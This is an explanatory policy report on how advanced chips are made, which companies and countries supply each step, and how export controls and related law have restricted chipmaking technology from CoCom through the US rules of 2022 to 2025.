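# Export controls and national-security law on advanced chipmaking know-how, and the dependence on Taiwan, Japan and the United States

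## How advanced chips are made and who can make them

Export controls on chipmaking restrict which chips, machines and technical knowledge companies may sell or share abroad. Western governments first applied them to chipmaking equipment during the Cold War. In recent years the United States, the Netherlands and Japan have used them to keep China from producing the most advanced chips. Taiwan, home of the largest maker of those chips, also prosecutes leaks of certain manufacturing secrets as national-security crimes.

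Nearly all advanced AI runs on such chips. Training a large model takes many thousands of them working together for weeks or months, so a country's supply of chips limits the computing power (compute) it has for training and running AI models. Very few companies can make the chips, and very few others can build the machines that a chip factory, or fab, needs. This concentration makes government control possible, but how far that control reaches depends on how the chips are made and who has each of the skills involved.

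### From design to package

A chip is a small piece of silicon carrying billions of transistors, which are electrical switches, and the wiring that connects them. Many companies that design chips, including Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, don't own a factory to make them. Engineers describe the circuit in code, and software turns the code into a layout, a map of every transistor and wire in every layer. The layout has to follow rules set by the foundry, the company that will manufacture the chip, because each foundry's process tolerates different shapes and spacings. Moving a finished design to another foundry therefore means redoing much of the work, which can take a year or more.

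The layout goes onto photomasks, plates that each hold the pattern for one layer. imec's *How are microchips made?* explains that producers melt and purify sand into silicon, then slice it into thin discs called wafers, each the base for hundreds of chips. Only about sixty of the biggest AI chips fit on a wafer. The fab then repeatedly adds, alters and removes material until the circuit is complete. Li's (2023) *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, written for the Dutch machine maker ASML, lists the stages as deposition, resist, lithography, etch, ionization and packaging.

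Deposition lays down a thin film of insulating, conducting or semiconducting material, sometimes a single layer of atoms at a time. A coater-developer then spreads photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid, over the spinning wafer and bakes it. In the next step, lithography, a scanner projects the mask's pattern onto the resist, and the light changes the resist's chemistry wherever it lands. Immersion DUV scanners use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) and keep a layer of water under the lens to sharpen the image. EUV scanners use extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nm. Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and be directed by mirrors. A fab without EUV can still print very fine patterns by splitting one layer across several immersion exposures, but this adds steps and makes misalignment between exposures more likely.

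The wafer goes back to the coater-developer, which washes away part of the resist and leaves a stencil. Etching then removes the material under the stencil's openings. At some stages another machine fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts, which is what Li's list means by ionization. Inspection continues throughout the process. KLA, a Californian company that makes the inspection machines, says each chip takes more than a thousand process steps. The defects it looks for are often smaller than 10 nm, while a human hair is about 75,000 nm wide.

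Finally, the fab tests the wafer and sends it for packaging. Samsung's *A short introduction to semiconductor fabrication* describes ordinary packaging, in which a diamond cutter separates the chips, a frame or circuit board connects each one to external circuits, and a moulded resin protects it from damp and shocks. AI chips need more elaborate packaging, which places the processor beside stacks of fast memory on a shared base. This packaging is so scarce that the shortage alone can delay deliveries.

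### Nodes and yield

The industry names each generation of manufacturing, or process node, after a length, such as 7 nm, 3 nm or 2 nm. After 2 nm, the names switch to angstroms, or tenths of a nanometre. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that leads the field, calls its next generation A14, for 14 angstroms or 1.4 nm. Decades ago the number matched the size of a part of the transistor, but it no longer measures anything on the chip. The most closely spaced wires on a 3 nm chip still repeat every twenty-odd nanometres. Manufacturers now use a smaller number to promise more transistors in the same area, running faster or on less power.

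Because process names are labels, the definition of "advanced" varies by source. TSMC (2026) counts chips at 7 nm and below as advanced. The US export rules of October 2022 set the threshold at 16 nm for logic chips, which process information, and set separate limits for memory chips. A market share "in advanced chips" can therefore vary considerably depending on the definition used.

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. In a simple textbook model, defects fall at random and the yield is e^(−A×D), where A is the area of the chip in square centimetres and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. With D at 0.1, a phone-sized chip of one square centimetre yields about 90%. An AI chip of eight square centimetres yields about 45%, or 27 working chips from a wafer that holds 60. If the defect density doubles, the small chip still yields 82%, but the large one drops to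 20%, or 12 working chips. Designers reduce the loss by switching off faulty blocks and selling the rest of the chip, but the large chips that AI depends on still lose the most yield when a fab has more defects.

More steps also mean fewer working chips. If each of a thousand steps ruins one chip in a thousand, only 37% survive. For 90% to survive, each step can ruin no more than about one in ten thousand.

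### Why the right machines are not enough

Machines account for 70–80% of the $10–20 billion cost of a new fab, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a briefing from the AI policy think tank IAPS. A company with the money and permission to buy the same machines as TSMC could still produce mostly unusable chips if it lacked the know-how. Etching is a good example.

To etch millions of deep, narrow holes through an insulating film, each stopping exactly at the metal beneath, a fab places the wafer in a vacuum chamber. The machine lets in a mix of gases, typically containing fluorine, and radio-frequency power turns them into a plasma of charged ions and reactive fragments. The fragments erode the film in every direction, but an electric field drives the ions straight down, so the bottom of each hole erodes faster than the walls.

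Each setting is a compromise. At higher pressure the ions collide more and arrive at a slant, which makes the holes bow outward. Lower pressure keeps the holes straight but usually slows the etch. One gas in the mixture may coat the hole's walls with a protective film, but too little of it lets the hole widen and too much clogs the hole before it reaches the metal. Stopping the etch a few seconds early leaves a thin layer of insulator that blocks the connection, while running it too long damages the layer below. The settings also interact, so correcting one upsets others. Narrow holes etch more slowly than wide ones, the edge of a wafer etches differently from its centre, and residue builds up on the chamber walls, so later wafers come out differently from earlier ones.

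Engineers refine the etching process by measuring its results. The plasma's glow changes colour when the etch reaches a new material, which helps them tell when to stop. They measure the width of the holes with electron microscopes and cut samples in half to see the holes' shape. Electrical tests, sometimes weeks later, reveal which holes failed. If the holes at the wafer's edge are a nanometre too wide, an engineer might change the gas flow or temperature there, run more wafers, and check that the change hasn't caused problems fifty steps later. KLA divides its part of this work into inspection, which finds defects, metrology, which measures features, and data analysis.

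Months of such trials produce a recipe, which is a timed sequence of gases, pressures, powers and temperatures, with the tolerances for each and a record of what did not work. The record of failures may be as valuable as the recipe, since a competitor could use it to avoid repeating those experiments. A new fab can buy the machine and a starting recipe from the toolmaker, but the toolmaker cannot supply the other thousand steps that the recipe has to fit.

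Toolmakers, the companies that build chipmaking machines, hold some of the know-how. *TSMC secrets leak puts Japan's Tokyo Electron on hot seat* (Mochizuki and Wu, 2025) reports that Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, sees its customers' technology plans ten years ahead. Its chief executive, Toshiki Kawai, has said this collaboration helps keep the company ahead of its rivals. Chipmakers and toolmakers develop each new step together, which would be hard to do without showing each other their secrets.

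### Who supplies what

Donald Trump was wrong when he said on December 4, 2026, that TSMC makes almost all of the world's chips. *TSMC makes nowhere near all the world's chips* (News Made Clear, 2026) notes that GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, shipped the equivalent of 2.3 million standard wafers in 2025 against TSMC's 15 million, and that Micron makes its own memory chips. The better-known claim is that TSMC makes over 90% of the most advanced logic chips, a figure that the US Commerce Department reported in April 2024. *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* (Kumar, 2026) applies that figure to "advanced chips" generally and adds that TSMC makes more than half of all chips, which is much harder to support.

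TSMC took 75% of the world's foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 69% at the end of 2024, according to the research firm Counterpoint. The newer figure is reported in Voltgrid News' *TSMC Hits 75% of Pure-Play Foundry Revenue in Q3* (2026), and the older one is in Counterpoint Research's *Global semiconductor foundry market share*. Samsung of South Korea had 6.4% in the third quarter of 2026, and SMIC, China's leading foundry, had about 5%. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) gives a separate count for the second quarter by TrendForce, a Taipei firm. TrendForce's 72.5% is within a percentage point of Counterpoint's figure for that quarter.

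Samsung and Intel are the only plausible substitutes for TSMC at the newest node, but they trail it in volume. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that both had 2 nm products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC's customers did. *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%* (黃, 2026) reports that 2 nm brought in 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter. That is more than $3 billion from a node that was still ramping up. Samsung's entire foundry business, with 6.4% of a market of about $62 billion, had revenue of roughly $4 billion. According to Counterpoint, Samsung must improve its 2 nm yield to win orders.

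A chip designer willing to redo its design could probably get some 2 nm chips from Samsung or Intel within a year or two. Replacing TSMC's volume would take far longer, because its rivals would have to build and equip fabs and then raise their yields. TSMC is also building fabs outside Taiwan, which moves some of the risk but doesn't add a competitor.

ASML is the only maker of EUV scanners, which have no substitute and cost up to nearly $400 million each. It was also the largest toolmaker of 2025, with revenue of $27.5 billion, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*. ASML needed 17 years and €6 billion of research, which IAPS uses as the measure of what a newcomer faces. Knowing that the technology works should save a newcomer some time, but it would also have to replace ASML's suppliers, among them the German firm Zeiss, which polishes the mirrors.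 For immersion DUV, Nikon of Japan is a second source. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an early 2023 analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, put the Dutch and Japanese share of lithography scanners and steppers (an older type of the same machine) at more than 99% in 2019. It estimated that China's best lithography firm, SMEE, was more than fifteen years behind.

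Japan supplies a wide range of chipmaking equipment and materials, though its role is less visible. Tokyo Electron had 91% of the market for coater-developers in 2025, according to the investor-research firm Envalith. Screen, a smaller Kyoto company, offers an alternative, but at nowhere near that scale. Photoresist comes mostly from a few Japanese chemical companies, including JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu. A fab that changes its resist has to retune the exposure and etching steps that follow, so even a chemically similar product can take many months to bring into use. Silicon wafers are easier to get from outside Japan. Shin-Etsu and Sumco lead the market, but Taiwanese, German and South Korean companies also make good ones.

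American companies hold most of the rest of the equipment market. Applied Materials and Lam Research dominate deposition and etching, and KLA dominates inspection. CSIS estimated in 2023, based on expert judgement rather than a model, that China alone would probably need decades to replace the equipment the United States had stopped selling, but could recover in as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. The second estimate matters more because it implies that the American position holds only as long as the allies agree not to fill the gap. They could already fill it in some areas. Envalith credits Tokyo Electron with the whole market for one etching step in the newest transistors, in which gas must etch sideways between stacked sheets of silicon without thinning them.

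Chip design software comes mainly from Synopsys and Cadence, both based in California, and Siemens EDA, which is German-owned but began in Oregon. Developers of a full replacement for this software at the newest nodes must test it with a foundry that already runs those nodes, so a country without access to such foundries will struggle to develop the software too. Export controls would have the least effect on ordinary packaging. IAPS considers that China has already caught up there and in chip testing.

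No country can make advanced chips entirely on its own. Taiwan's fabs would stall without Dutch scanners, Japanese resist and American etchers, and the makers of those machines would lose their best customer without Taiwan. The toolmakers also depend on China for income. Mochizuki and Wu put China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales at roughly 40% in August 2025. A government that blocks exports of its part of the supply chain hurts its own companies first and gives foreign competitors a reason to spend the billions needed to replace them.

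### Chip, machine and know-how

A government can try to block exports of finished chips, the machines that make them, or the knowledge of how to run those machines. Chips are the hardest to track because they are small, valuable and sold in very large numbers, and a buyer can order them through a front company in a third country and ship them on. A foreign customer can also rent chips over the internet without moving them across a border. However, each diverted chip adds only its own computing power, and newer models make it obsolete within a few years.

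A diverted machine does more damage because it keeps producing chips, but it is also much easier to watch. An EUV scanner weighs well over a hundred tonnes, can be bought only from ASML, and needs ASML's engineers and parts to keep running. Kumar mentions reports from May 2024 that ASML can disable the machines remotely. No EUV scanner has reached a Chinese fab through legal export, and IAPS rates the denial of EUV among the most effective restrictions.

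Fabs can get around the export controls by lawfully buying older equipment for ordinary chips and then using it for advanced ones. Huawei, a Chinese technology company under US sanctions, has used networks of affiliates to obtain immersion DUV scanners that it could not have bought under its own name, according to IAPS. American inspectors need permission from the Chinese authorities to check where a machine ended up.

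People can take know-how in a file, a photograph or their memory, and the owner still has the original, so a theft may go unnoticed for months. To prevent theft at its new fab in Nanjing, Kumar writes, TSMC kept the most sensitive data on servers in Taiwan and sent it over a dedicated encrypted line in a form that worked only once. It also used magnetic paper for printouts, which set off an alarm at the door. Kumar also recounts ASML's accusation that an engineer on its American staff passed trade secrets to China. California issued an arrest warrant, but the engineer had already left and now runs a chip company in China.

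Hiring engineers is a slower way to acquire know-how than stealing it, but it is often legal. Engineers who change employers still remember which pressure settings failed, and customs officers cannot inspect for that knowledge. How useful a stolen recipe is depends on who receives it. Settings for a 2 nm etch are of limited use to a fab that cannot buy EUV scanners, but a company with the right machines and poor yields could use them almost at once. Most such companies are in countries friendly to Taiwan.

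## Export controls on chipmaking from 1949 to 2021

### CoCom

Western governments began coordinating their export controls in 1949, the year the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. That November they agreed to form the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which started work in January 1950 and met in Paris. Its members came to include most of NATO, Japan and Australia. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) traces the controls to NATO's strategy of staying technologically ahead of its opponents. To keep that lead, the allies had to restrict weapons and also dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

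CoCom had no founding treaty and no power to punish anyone. Its founders probably never wrote their agreement down, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, part of a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Members met in secret, drew up common lists of restricted goods and applied them through their own national laws. At first, US aid kept the members together. Western Europe received almost $6.3 billion in 1949, while its trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. European members had meanwhile pressed for looser controls, and the embargo list shrank from 285 items in January 1952 to 118 in July 1958. During the Korean War, members set stricter limits on China than on the Soviet Union, a difference they ended in 1957.

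A company that wanted to sell a banned item needed its government to ask CoCom for an exception, and every member had to agree. Each government could therefore veto some of the others' exports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* (2023). The United States used its veto more than any other member. It also asked for the most exceptions, probably because American companies led the world in computers. In 1978 CoCom approved 1,035 exceptions, of which 500 were American.

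The Cold War controls covered chipmaking equipment, according to IAPS. Some Americans were already worried about know-how. J. Fred Bucy, president of the chipmaker Texas Instruments, chaired a Defense Department task force on technology exports in the 1970s. He defined technology as the "specific know-how" needed to design and manufacture a product, as distinct from the product itself. US export rules still separate the two, so a company may need one licence to ship a machine and another to teach a foreign customer how to build it.

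### The Toshiba-Kongsberg affair

CoCom's controls depended on exporters telling their governments the truth. In the early 1980s a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB wanted machines that could cut quieter submarine propellers. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how the organisation used a small Japanese trading firm to approach Toshiba Machine, a machine-tool maker in which Toshiba held just over half the shares. Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four computer-controlled milling machines for $17.4 million in 1981 and four more for $10.7 million in 1983.

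The machines from the 1981 deal were two storeys high and could shape propellers nine metres across. They moved along nine axes at once, which allowed them to cut very smooth blades. CoCom's rules banned sales of machines with three or more independent axes to the Soviet bloc. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry it was exporting a simpler two-axis model for a civilian plant in Leningrad. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian manufacturer, supplied the computers that guided the cutting and told its government the computers were for less capable machinery. Both governments approved the exports.

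Accounts differ on how the sales came to light. In one, an employee of the trading firm reported them to CoCom after trying to blackmail colleagues and Toshiba Machine. In the other, the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and traced the change to the sales. Estimates of the cost to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, so the actual figure was very uncertain. There was less doubt about who was to blame. A lawyer who led Toshiba's own investigation told the Christian Science Monitor in September 1987 that the sales were deliberate and that Toshiba Machine's top management had approved them.

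Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million, and Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company. Many in the US Congress also wanted to punish Toshiba, the parent company. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Sale 'Criminal,' Japanese Says* (1987) reported that the Senate had voted to ban Toshiba products, including televisions and computers, for two to five years. The Reagan administration opposed mandatory penalties because, according to a document the CIA later released, they would make allies less willing to cooperate on export controls and could provoke retaliation.

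The final US penalties were milder than the Senate's. In December 1988 President Reagan signed *Executive Order 12661*, which barred federal agencies from buying from Toshiba, Kongsberg and two of their subsidiaries for three years, with some exceptions. The order banned imports only from Toshiba Machine and the Kongsberg trading company, so American shops could keep selling Toshiba televisions. Congress also passed a law in 1988, reproduced in Justia's *2012 US Code* (2012), that provided for penalties on foreign companies and their parent companies if future violations seriously strengthened the Soviet bloc's military.

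Toshiba may also have sold the Soviet bloc the means to make chips. In March 1988, *Toshiba Computer Technology Sales Are Cited in New Charges* cited anonymous congressional sources who described secret US intelligence reports. The sources said Toshiba had sold Czechoslovakia a complete chip factory in 1979 and East Germany a more advanced assembly line in 1986. They called the East German sale clearly illegal and the Czechoslovak sale legally questionable. These anonymous accounts of secret reports are much weaker evidence than Toshiba's admission in the propeller case.

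### The Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed, and its members dissolved it in March 1994. Two years later they joined Russia and several other countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which took over the existing controls on chipmaking equipment. Wassenaar has more than forty members, compared with at most 17 in CoCom, but has much less influence over what its members export.

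John Holum, a senior State Department official, told the US Senate in 2000 that "Wassenaar is not and cannot be COCOM." A Wassenaar member that wants to export a listed item decides for itself and notifies the others. It can approve a sale that another member has refused, as long as it consults that member first. The founding document also rules out directing the arrangement against "any state or group of states".

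Adding an item to the Wassenaar control list requires consensus, so Russia can block any proposal. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* explains that members usually get only one opportunity a year and that an addition can take up to three years even in favourable conditions. New process nodes can arrive faster than that, so members could still be discussing the equipment for one node when the next goes into production. TSMC reported on its *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* (2020) that it was making 5 nm chips in volume and planned to do the same at 3 nm in the second half of 2022.

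These limits mattered less after the attacks of September 2001, when the United States was more concerned with terrorist groups than with rival states. By the late 2010s, US officials saw China's chip industry as a security problem. They could not single out China through Wassenaar, and most allied governments had built their own export controls around its lists.

### How US law reaches foreign products

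In 2018 Congress gave the US government a firmer legal basis for acting alone. Earlier export control laws had lapsed at times, and presidents had used emergency powers to keep the rules in force. The Export Control Reform Act, which President Trump signed that August as part of the annual defence bill, was the first permanent law to authorise the controls without an emergency. Under the act, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes the rules, can change them without consulting the public, so a new control can take effect on the day BIS issues it. Congress wrote in the act that controls work best when several countries apply them, but it did not require BIS to wait for other countries.

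BIS restricts individual organisations through its Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send a listed organisation anything covered by BIS's rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decides which organisations to list. The committee needs specific facts that give it reasonable cause to believe that an organisation has acted, or may act, against US national security or foreign policy. A majority can add a name, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. BIS listed Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates in May 2019, citing a US indictment that accused the company of breaking American law and deceiving investigators. It added 46 more affiliates that August.

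The EAR can cover American goods anywhere, and foreign goods because of their American content. For foreign goods, BIS applies a *de minimis* test, which compares the value of a product's controlled American content with the value of the whole product. The threshold is 25% for most destinations, including China. A $10 million Japanese machine with $2 million of controlled American parts would be below the threshold, at 20%, and its maker would need no US licence on that ground. With $3 million of such parts, it would exceed the threshold.

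The foreign direct product rule, which dates from the Cold War, extends the EAR to certain goods made abroad with American technology or software. Before 2020 it applied mainly to products that BIS already controlled for national security reasons, which did not include ordinary smartphone chips. The *de minimis* test did not cover such a chip either, even if TSMC used dozens of American machines to make it, because those machines do not become part of the chip. Huawei's listing therefore cut it off from many American suppliers, but it could still order its own chips from TSMC.

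### The Huawei rules of 2020

Huawei's in-house unit HiSilicon designed those chips. BIS argued that HiSilicon was undermining the Entity List by using foreign foundries that relied on American tools, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Imposes Additional Trade Restrictions on Huawei*, a law firm's summary. On May 15, 2020, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to cover Huawei and its listed affiliates (Federal Register, 2020).

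HiSilicon's engineers in China first design the circuit, typically with American software. Under the new rule, using that software makes the design itself subject to the EAR, even if no American worked on it and the file never left China.

HiSilicon then sends the design to TSMC in Taiwan, whose fab contains American etching, deposition and inspection machines. The rule applies if any equipment essential to making the chip, including test equipment, is a direct product of specified American technology or software. BIS listed sixteen categories of such technology and software, some of which it otherwise controls only lightly. A machine built outside the United States also counts if its maker used the specified American technology. No advanced fab could operate without such equipment.

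The finished chip falls under the EAR because the fab uses American equipment, the design comes from Huawei, and TSMC knows the chip is going to Huawei, which placed the order. HiSilicon could not have avoided this by switching to Chinese design software, because the fab would still use American equipment. TSMC therefore needs a licence from BIS to send the chip from Taiwan to China, even if it contains no American parts and never enters the United States. BIS refuses such licences by default.

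The May rule left a large gap because it covered only chips that Huawei had designed. Huawei could still buy standard chips that another company had designed and a foundry had made on the same American machines. BIS closed the gap in August with *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020). The new version applied regardless of who had designed the chip, provided the seller knew that the chip would go into a Huawei product or that Huawei was a party to the sale. BIS also listed 38 more affiliates, which brought the total to 153 Huawei companies, but it agreed to consider license applications case by case for items that could support only 4G or older networks.

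Several companies had complained about the May rule. One asked how a supplier could trace all its customers' supply and design chains, and BIS referred it to existing guidance on how much exporters should find out about their buyers. An industry association wanted an exemption for older technology, such as 28 nm and 130 nm chips for radio equipment, arguing that it mattered much less for security. BIS refused because it wanted to review every transaction with Huawei. The 2020 rules thus restricted one company's access to both old and new chips, whereas the October 2022 rules restricted advanced chipmaking across China.

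TSMC stopped taking orders from Huawei on the day of the May rule. Its chairman, Mark Liu, told investors in July that it had no plans to ship wafers to Huawei after September 14, as quoted in China Economic Review's *TSMC cuts off computer chip sales to Huawei under US sanctions*. Both dates came from the rule, which let foundries finish chips already in production if they shipped them within four months. BIS had consulted chipmakers about the length of this period and later turned down a request to extend it to six months.

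Huawei had been TSMC's second-largest customer, according to Caixin's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020). TSMC still expected its dollar revenue to grow by more than 20% in 2020. Its finance chief admitted that some short-term impact was inevitable, but its chief executive expected other customers to fill the capacity, even at 5 nm, then its newest node. TSMC therefore had less reason to fight the rule than a foundry with idle production lines would have had. It also depended on American machines and parts, and on the day of the May rule it announced that it would build a fab in Arizona with support from the US government.

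### Keeping EUV machines out of China

Chinese companies could avoid depending on TSMC if SMIC learned to make equally advanced chips, but SMIC needed ASML's EUV machines to do that efficiently. In 2018, two years before the Huawei rules, the Trump administration began working with the Dutch government to block those sales, according to *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026) by CNAS, a Washington think tank. US officials had to rely largely on persuasion because ASML assembles the machines in the Netherlands, and BIS did not extend the foreign direct product rule to foreign chipmaking machines as a class until December 2024.

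Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied Dutch officials to cancel a sale of chipmaking equipment to China, and White House staff shared a classified intelligence report with Prime Minister Mark Rutte, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (2020).

ASML already needed a Dutch dual-use licence to export an EUV machine, so the government could easily stop a sale quietly, without passing a law, naming China in a regulation or publishing its reasons. In *US lobbied hard to deny China EUV lithography*, Clarke recalls news reports from November 2019 that ASML could not ship a machine to SMIC because the licence had expired. It is hard to know how much American pressure mattered, because Reuters' account of the lobbying came from unnamed people and the Dutch government may have had concerns of its own. IAPS gives the Trump administration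 the credit.

Clarke notes that without EUV, Chinese companies could obtain leading-edge chips only by buying them from TSMC. The 2020 rules then stopped Huawei from doing so. In December 2020 BIS also put SMIC on the Entity List, with a presumption that BIS would refuse licences for items needed specifically to make chips at 10 nm or below. SMIC was the Chinese foundry best placed to replace TSMC, but it could not buy the machines that TSMC used.

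### The objection to extraterritorial rules

The Dutch government made its own decision about EUV, though under pressure. In TSMC's case, however, the US government applied American law directly to a sale between a Taiwanese company and a Chinese one. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, said in a 2022 interview that some allied governments "bristle" at this, in a passage that the Congressional Research Service reprints. They have good reason to object, because TSMC had bought many of its American machines before the rule existed, and the United States then changed what it could do with them.

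The US government replied that Huawei was using American technology to get around American restrictions. Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Department of Commerce Tightens Entity List Restrictions and Adds Huawei Entities* quotes BIS's complaint that Huawei had "worked through third parties to harness U.S. technology". This explains why BIS wanted the rule, but it doesn't settle whether it was legitimate. Huawei's orders from TSMC were lawful before May 2020, so calling them evasion assumes that American law should already have covered them.

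BIS's fairness argument is more persuasive. If American companies had to stop supplying Huawei while foreign companies could sell it similar goods made with American technology, the American companies would lose business and Huawei would lose very little. BIS therefore wanted these foreign-made goods to face the same licensing policy as American ones. Even so, foreign companies then bear part of the cost of an American security policy in which their governments had no say.

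Some of those governments may not mind the rule. Wolf said other allies "love" it because they share the American concerns but lack the legal powers or political will to act themselves. The Congressional Research Service says an American rule can also protect such governments from criticism at home and retaliation from China, since they can deny involvement. CSIS finds that no allied country has a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule.

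CNAS accepts that these powers do diplomatic harm but considers them justified, because American technology is used throughout the chip supply chain and gives the United States enormous leverage. That leverage would shrink if foreign chipmakers replaced their American machines, and each new use of the rule gives them another reason to try. In 2020 TSMC had no realistic way to replace its American machines.

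CoCom needed every member's agreement to add an item to its lists. Only American officials sit on the committee that controls the Entity List, and Taiwan had no vote on the rule that caused TSMC to lose its second-largest customer.

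## The US rules on making advanced chips, October 2022 to January 2025

Before October 2022, the US government restricted advanced chipmaking in China mainly by limiting sales to named companies. Suppliers needed a licence to sell to SMIC, but they could often sell the same machine to a Chinese fab that was not on the Entity List. On October 7, 2022, BIS issued a rule that applied to every fab in China making chips beyond certain technical limits, whoever owned it.

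Three later rules built on the October 2022 rule. In October 2023 BIS listed more machines and explained which fabs the rules covered. In December 2024 it extended US law to many machines built abroad, and in January 2025 it told foundries how to check who was really ordering their chips. The rules also restrict exports of finished AI chips. BIS put each rule into force before asking for comments. It received 43 comments on the first, and its replies often explain the controls better than the regulations do.

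### What counts as an advanced chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set one limit for each of three kinds of chip. A fab in China crosses the line if it makes any of the following:

- logic chips at 16 or 14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors
- NAND chips, which store data when the power is off, with 128 or more layers of memory cells
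- DRAM chips, a computer's working memory, with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less (half the distance at which the lines on the chip repeat)

The words "non-planar" make the logic limit harder to evade. Older transistors lie flat on the silicon. At around 16 nm, manufacturers began to build the part that carries the current as an upright fin, with the gate that switches the current wrapped around three sides of it. A fab that uses fins is over the limit even if it calls its process 20 nm.

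One company complained that "technology node" had no consistent technical meaning, and that a fab could use repeated exposures to print small features on a machine meant for larger ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed. Its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) tied the term to a table in a 2016 industry roadmap and gathered the three limits into a single definition, "advanced-node integrated circuits", which the later rules use. The limits for logic and NAND did not change.

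In December 2024 BIS replaced the 18 nm half-pitch limit for DRAM with two measurements, a memory cell area below 0.0019 square micrometres or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. The cell limit is equivalent to the old one, because a DRAM cell usually takes up six times the square of the half-pitch, and 6 × 18² is 1,944 square nanometres, or about 0.0019 square micrometres. In January 2025 BIS raised the cell limit to 0.0026 square micrometres, which corresponds to a half-pitch of about 21 nm and so brings in an older generation of DRAM. It also lowered the density limit to 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre and added chips with more than 3,000 of the vertical connections that manufacturers use to stack memory. Cell area is easier to check than a node name because an outside laboratory can measure it under an electron microscope.

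### The listed machines

BIS uses two kinds of control on chipmaking. One is a list of machines that need a licence for any buyer in China. The other covers unlisted goods going to an advanced fab or a Chinese toolmaker.

The 2022 list consisted largely of machines that deposit metals such as cobalt and tungsten. Fabs use these metals for the contacts and the lowest layers of wiring, which carry current to the transistors. As transistors shrink, these wires become so thin that they limit the speed of the chip.

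BIS narrowed one entry after a commenter pointed out that it covered a tungsten deposition method fabs had used for more than two decades, on chips at 90 nm and above. It also changed many descriptions from machines "capable of" a process to machines "designed for" it, because the first wording could also cover equipment for older chips. The new wording restricts exporters less, but a fab may be able to make a machine do more than it was designed to do.

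The 2023 rule extended the list to equipment for etching, cleaning and heat treatment, and for making and inspecting EUV masks. One new entry covers wet-etching machines that remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon. Fabs need this selectivity to make the newest transistors. They grow alternating layers of the two materials, then etch away the silicon-germanium from the side to leave thin sheets of silicon. At a ratio of 100 to 1, removing 20 nm of silicon-germanium also removes 0.2 nm of silicon. At 10 to 1, it would remove 2 nm, a large part of a sheet only about 5 nm thick.

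BIS dropped its controls on one group of plasma etchers in 2015 because countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement could supply them. In 2023 it brought back controls on the most precise etchers, reasoning that only Wassenaar members made those. BIS expected Wassenaar to adopt the new controls eventually, but considered the matter too urgent to wait.

The 2023 rule controls immersion DUV scanners according to their overlay, a measure of how accurately a machine prints one pattern on top of another. Overlay matters most to fabs that lack EUV and rely on repeated exposures. The rule covers scanners with an overlay of 1.5 nm or less, and a second group between 1.5 and 2.4 nm. BIS abolished the *de minimis* threshold for the second group, so a foreign scanner in that group with any controlled American content needs a US licence if it is going to an advanced logic fab. This does not apply to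 scanners from a country that controls such machines itself, as Japan had done since July 2023.

In December 2024 BIS added controls on another 24 types of machine and three types of software, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). BIS also clarified that a software key needs the same licence as the program it unlocks, so a Chinese chip designer that already has a copy of restricted design software needs a licence to renew its access.

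### Supplies for fabs and toolmakers

A fab also needs pumps, valves, chemicals and thousands of spare parts that are not on any list of advanced equipment. Under the 2022 rule, a supplier needs a licence to send anything covered by the EAR to a Chinese facility that makes advanced chips, if the supplier knows or has reason to know that the facility will use the item to develop or produce chips. BIS generally refuses these licences.

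Suppliers often can't tell what a fab makes. A supplier that knows its goods will be used to make chips in China, but not at which node, needs a licence for chipmaking machines, materials, software and technology. A distributor may know that some of its customers make only older chips but not know what the others make. BIS told one commenter that such a distributor needs a licence for the whole shipment unless it can separate out the goods that will not be used to make chips in China. BIS admitted that this was difficult for some exporters and said the rule would have less effect on Chinese companies that told their suppliers what they made.

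The control applies to a whole building, so an older production line also loses its American supplies if it shares a building with an advanced one. This gives Chinese chipmakers a reason to house the two separately. In 2023 BIS confirmed that research fabs are covered if they produce any advanced chips. It exempted offices that only design chips, as well as ordinary packaging and testing.

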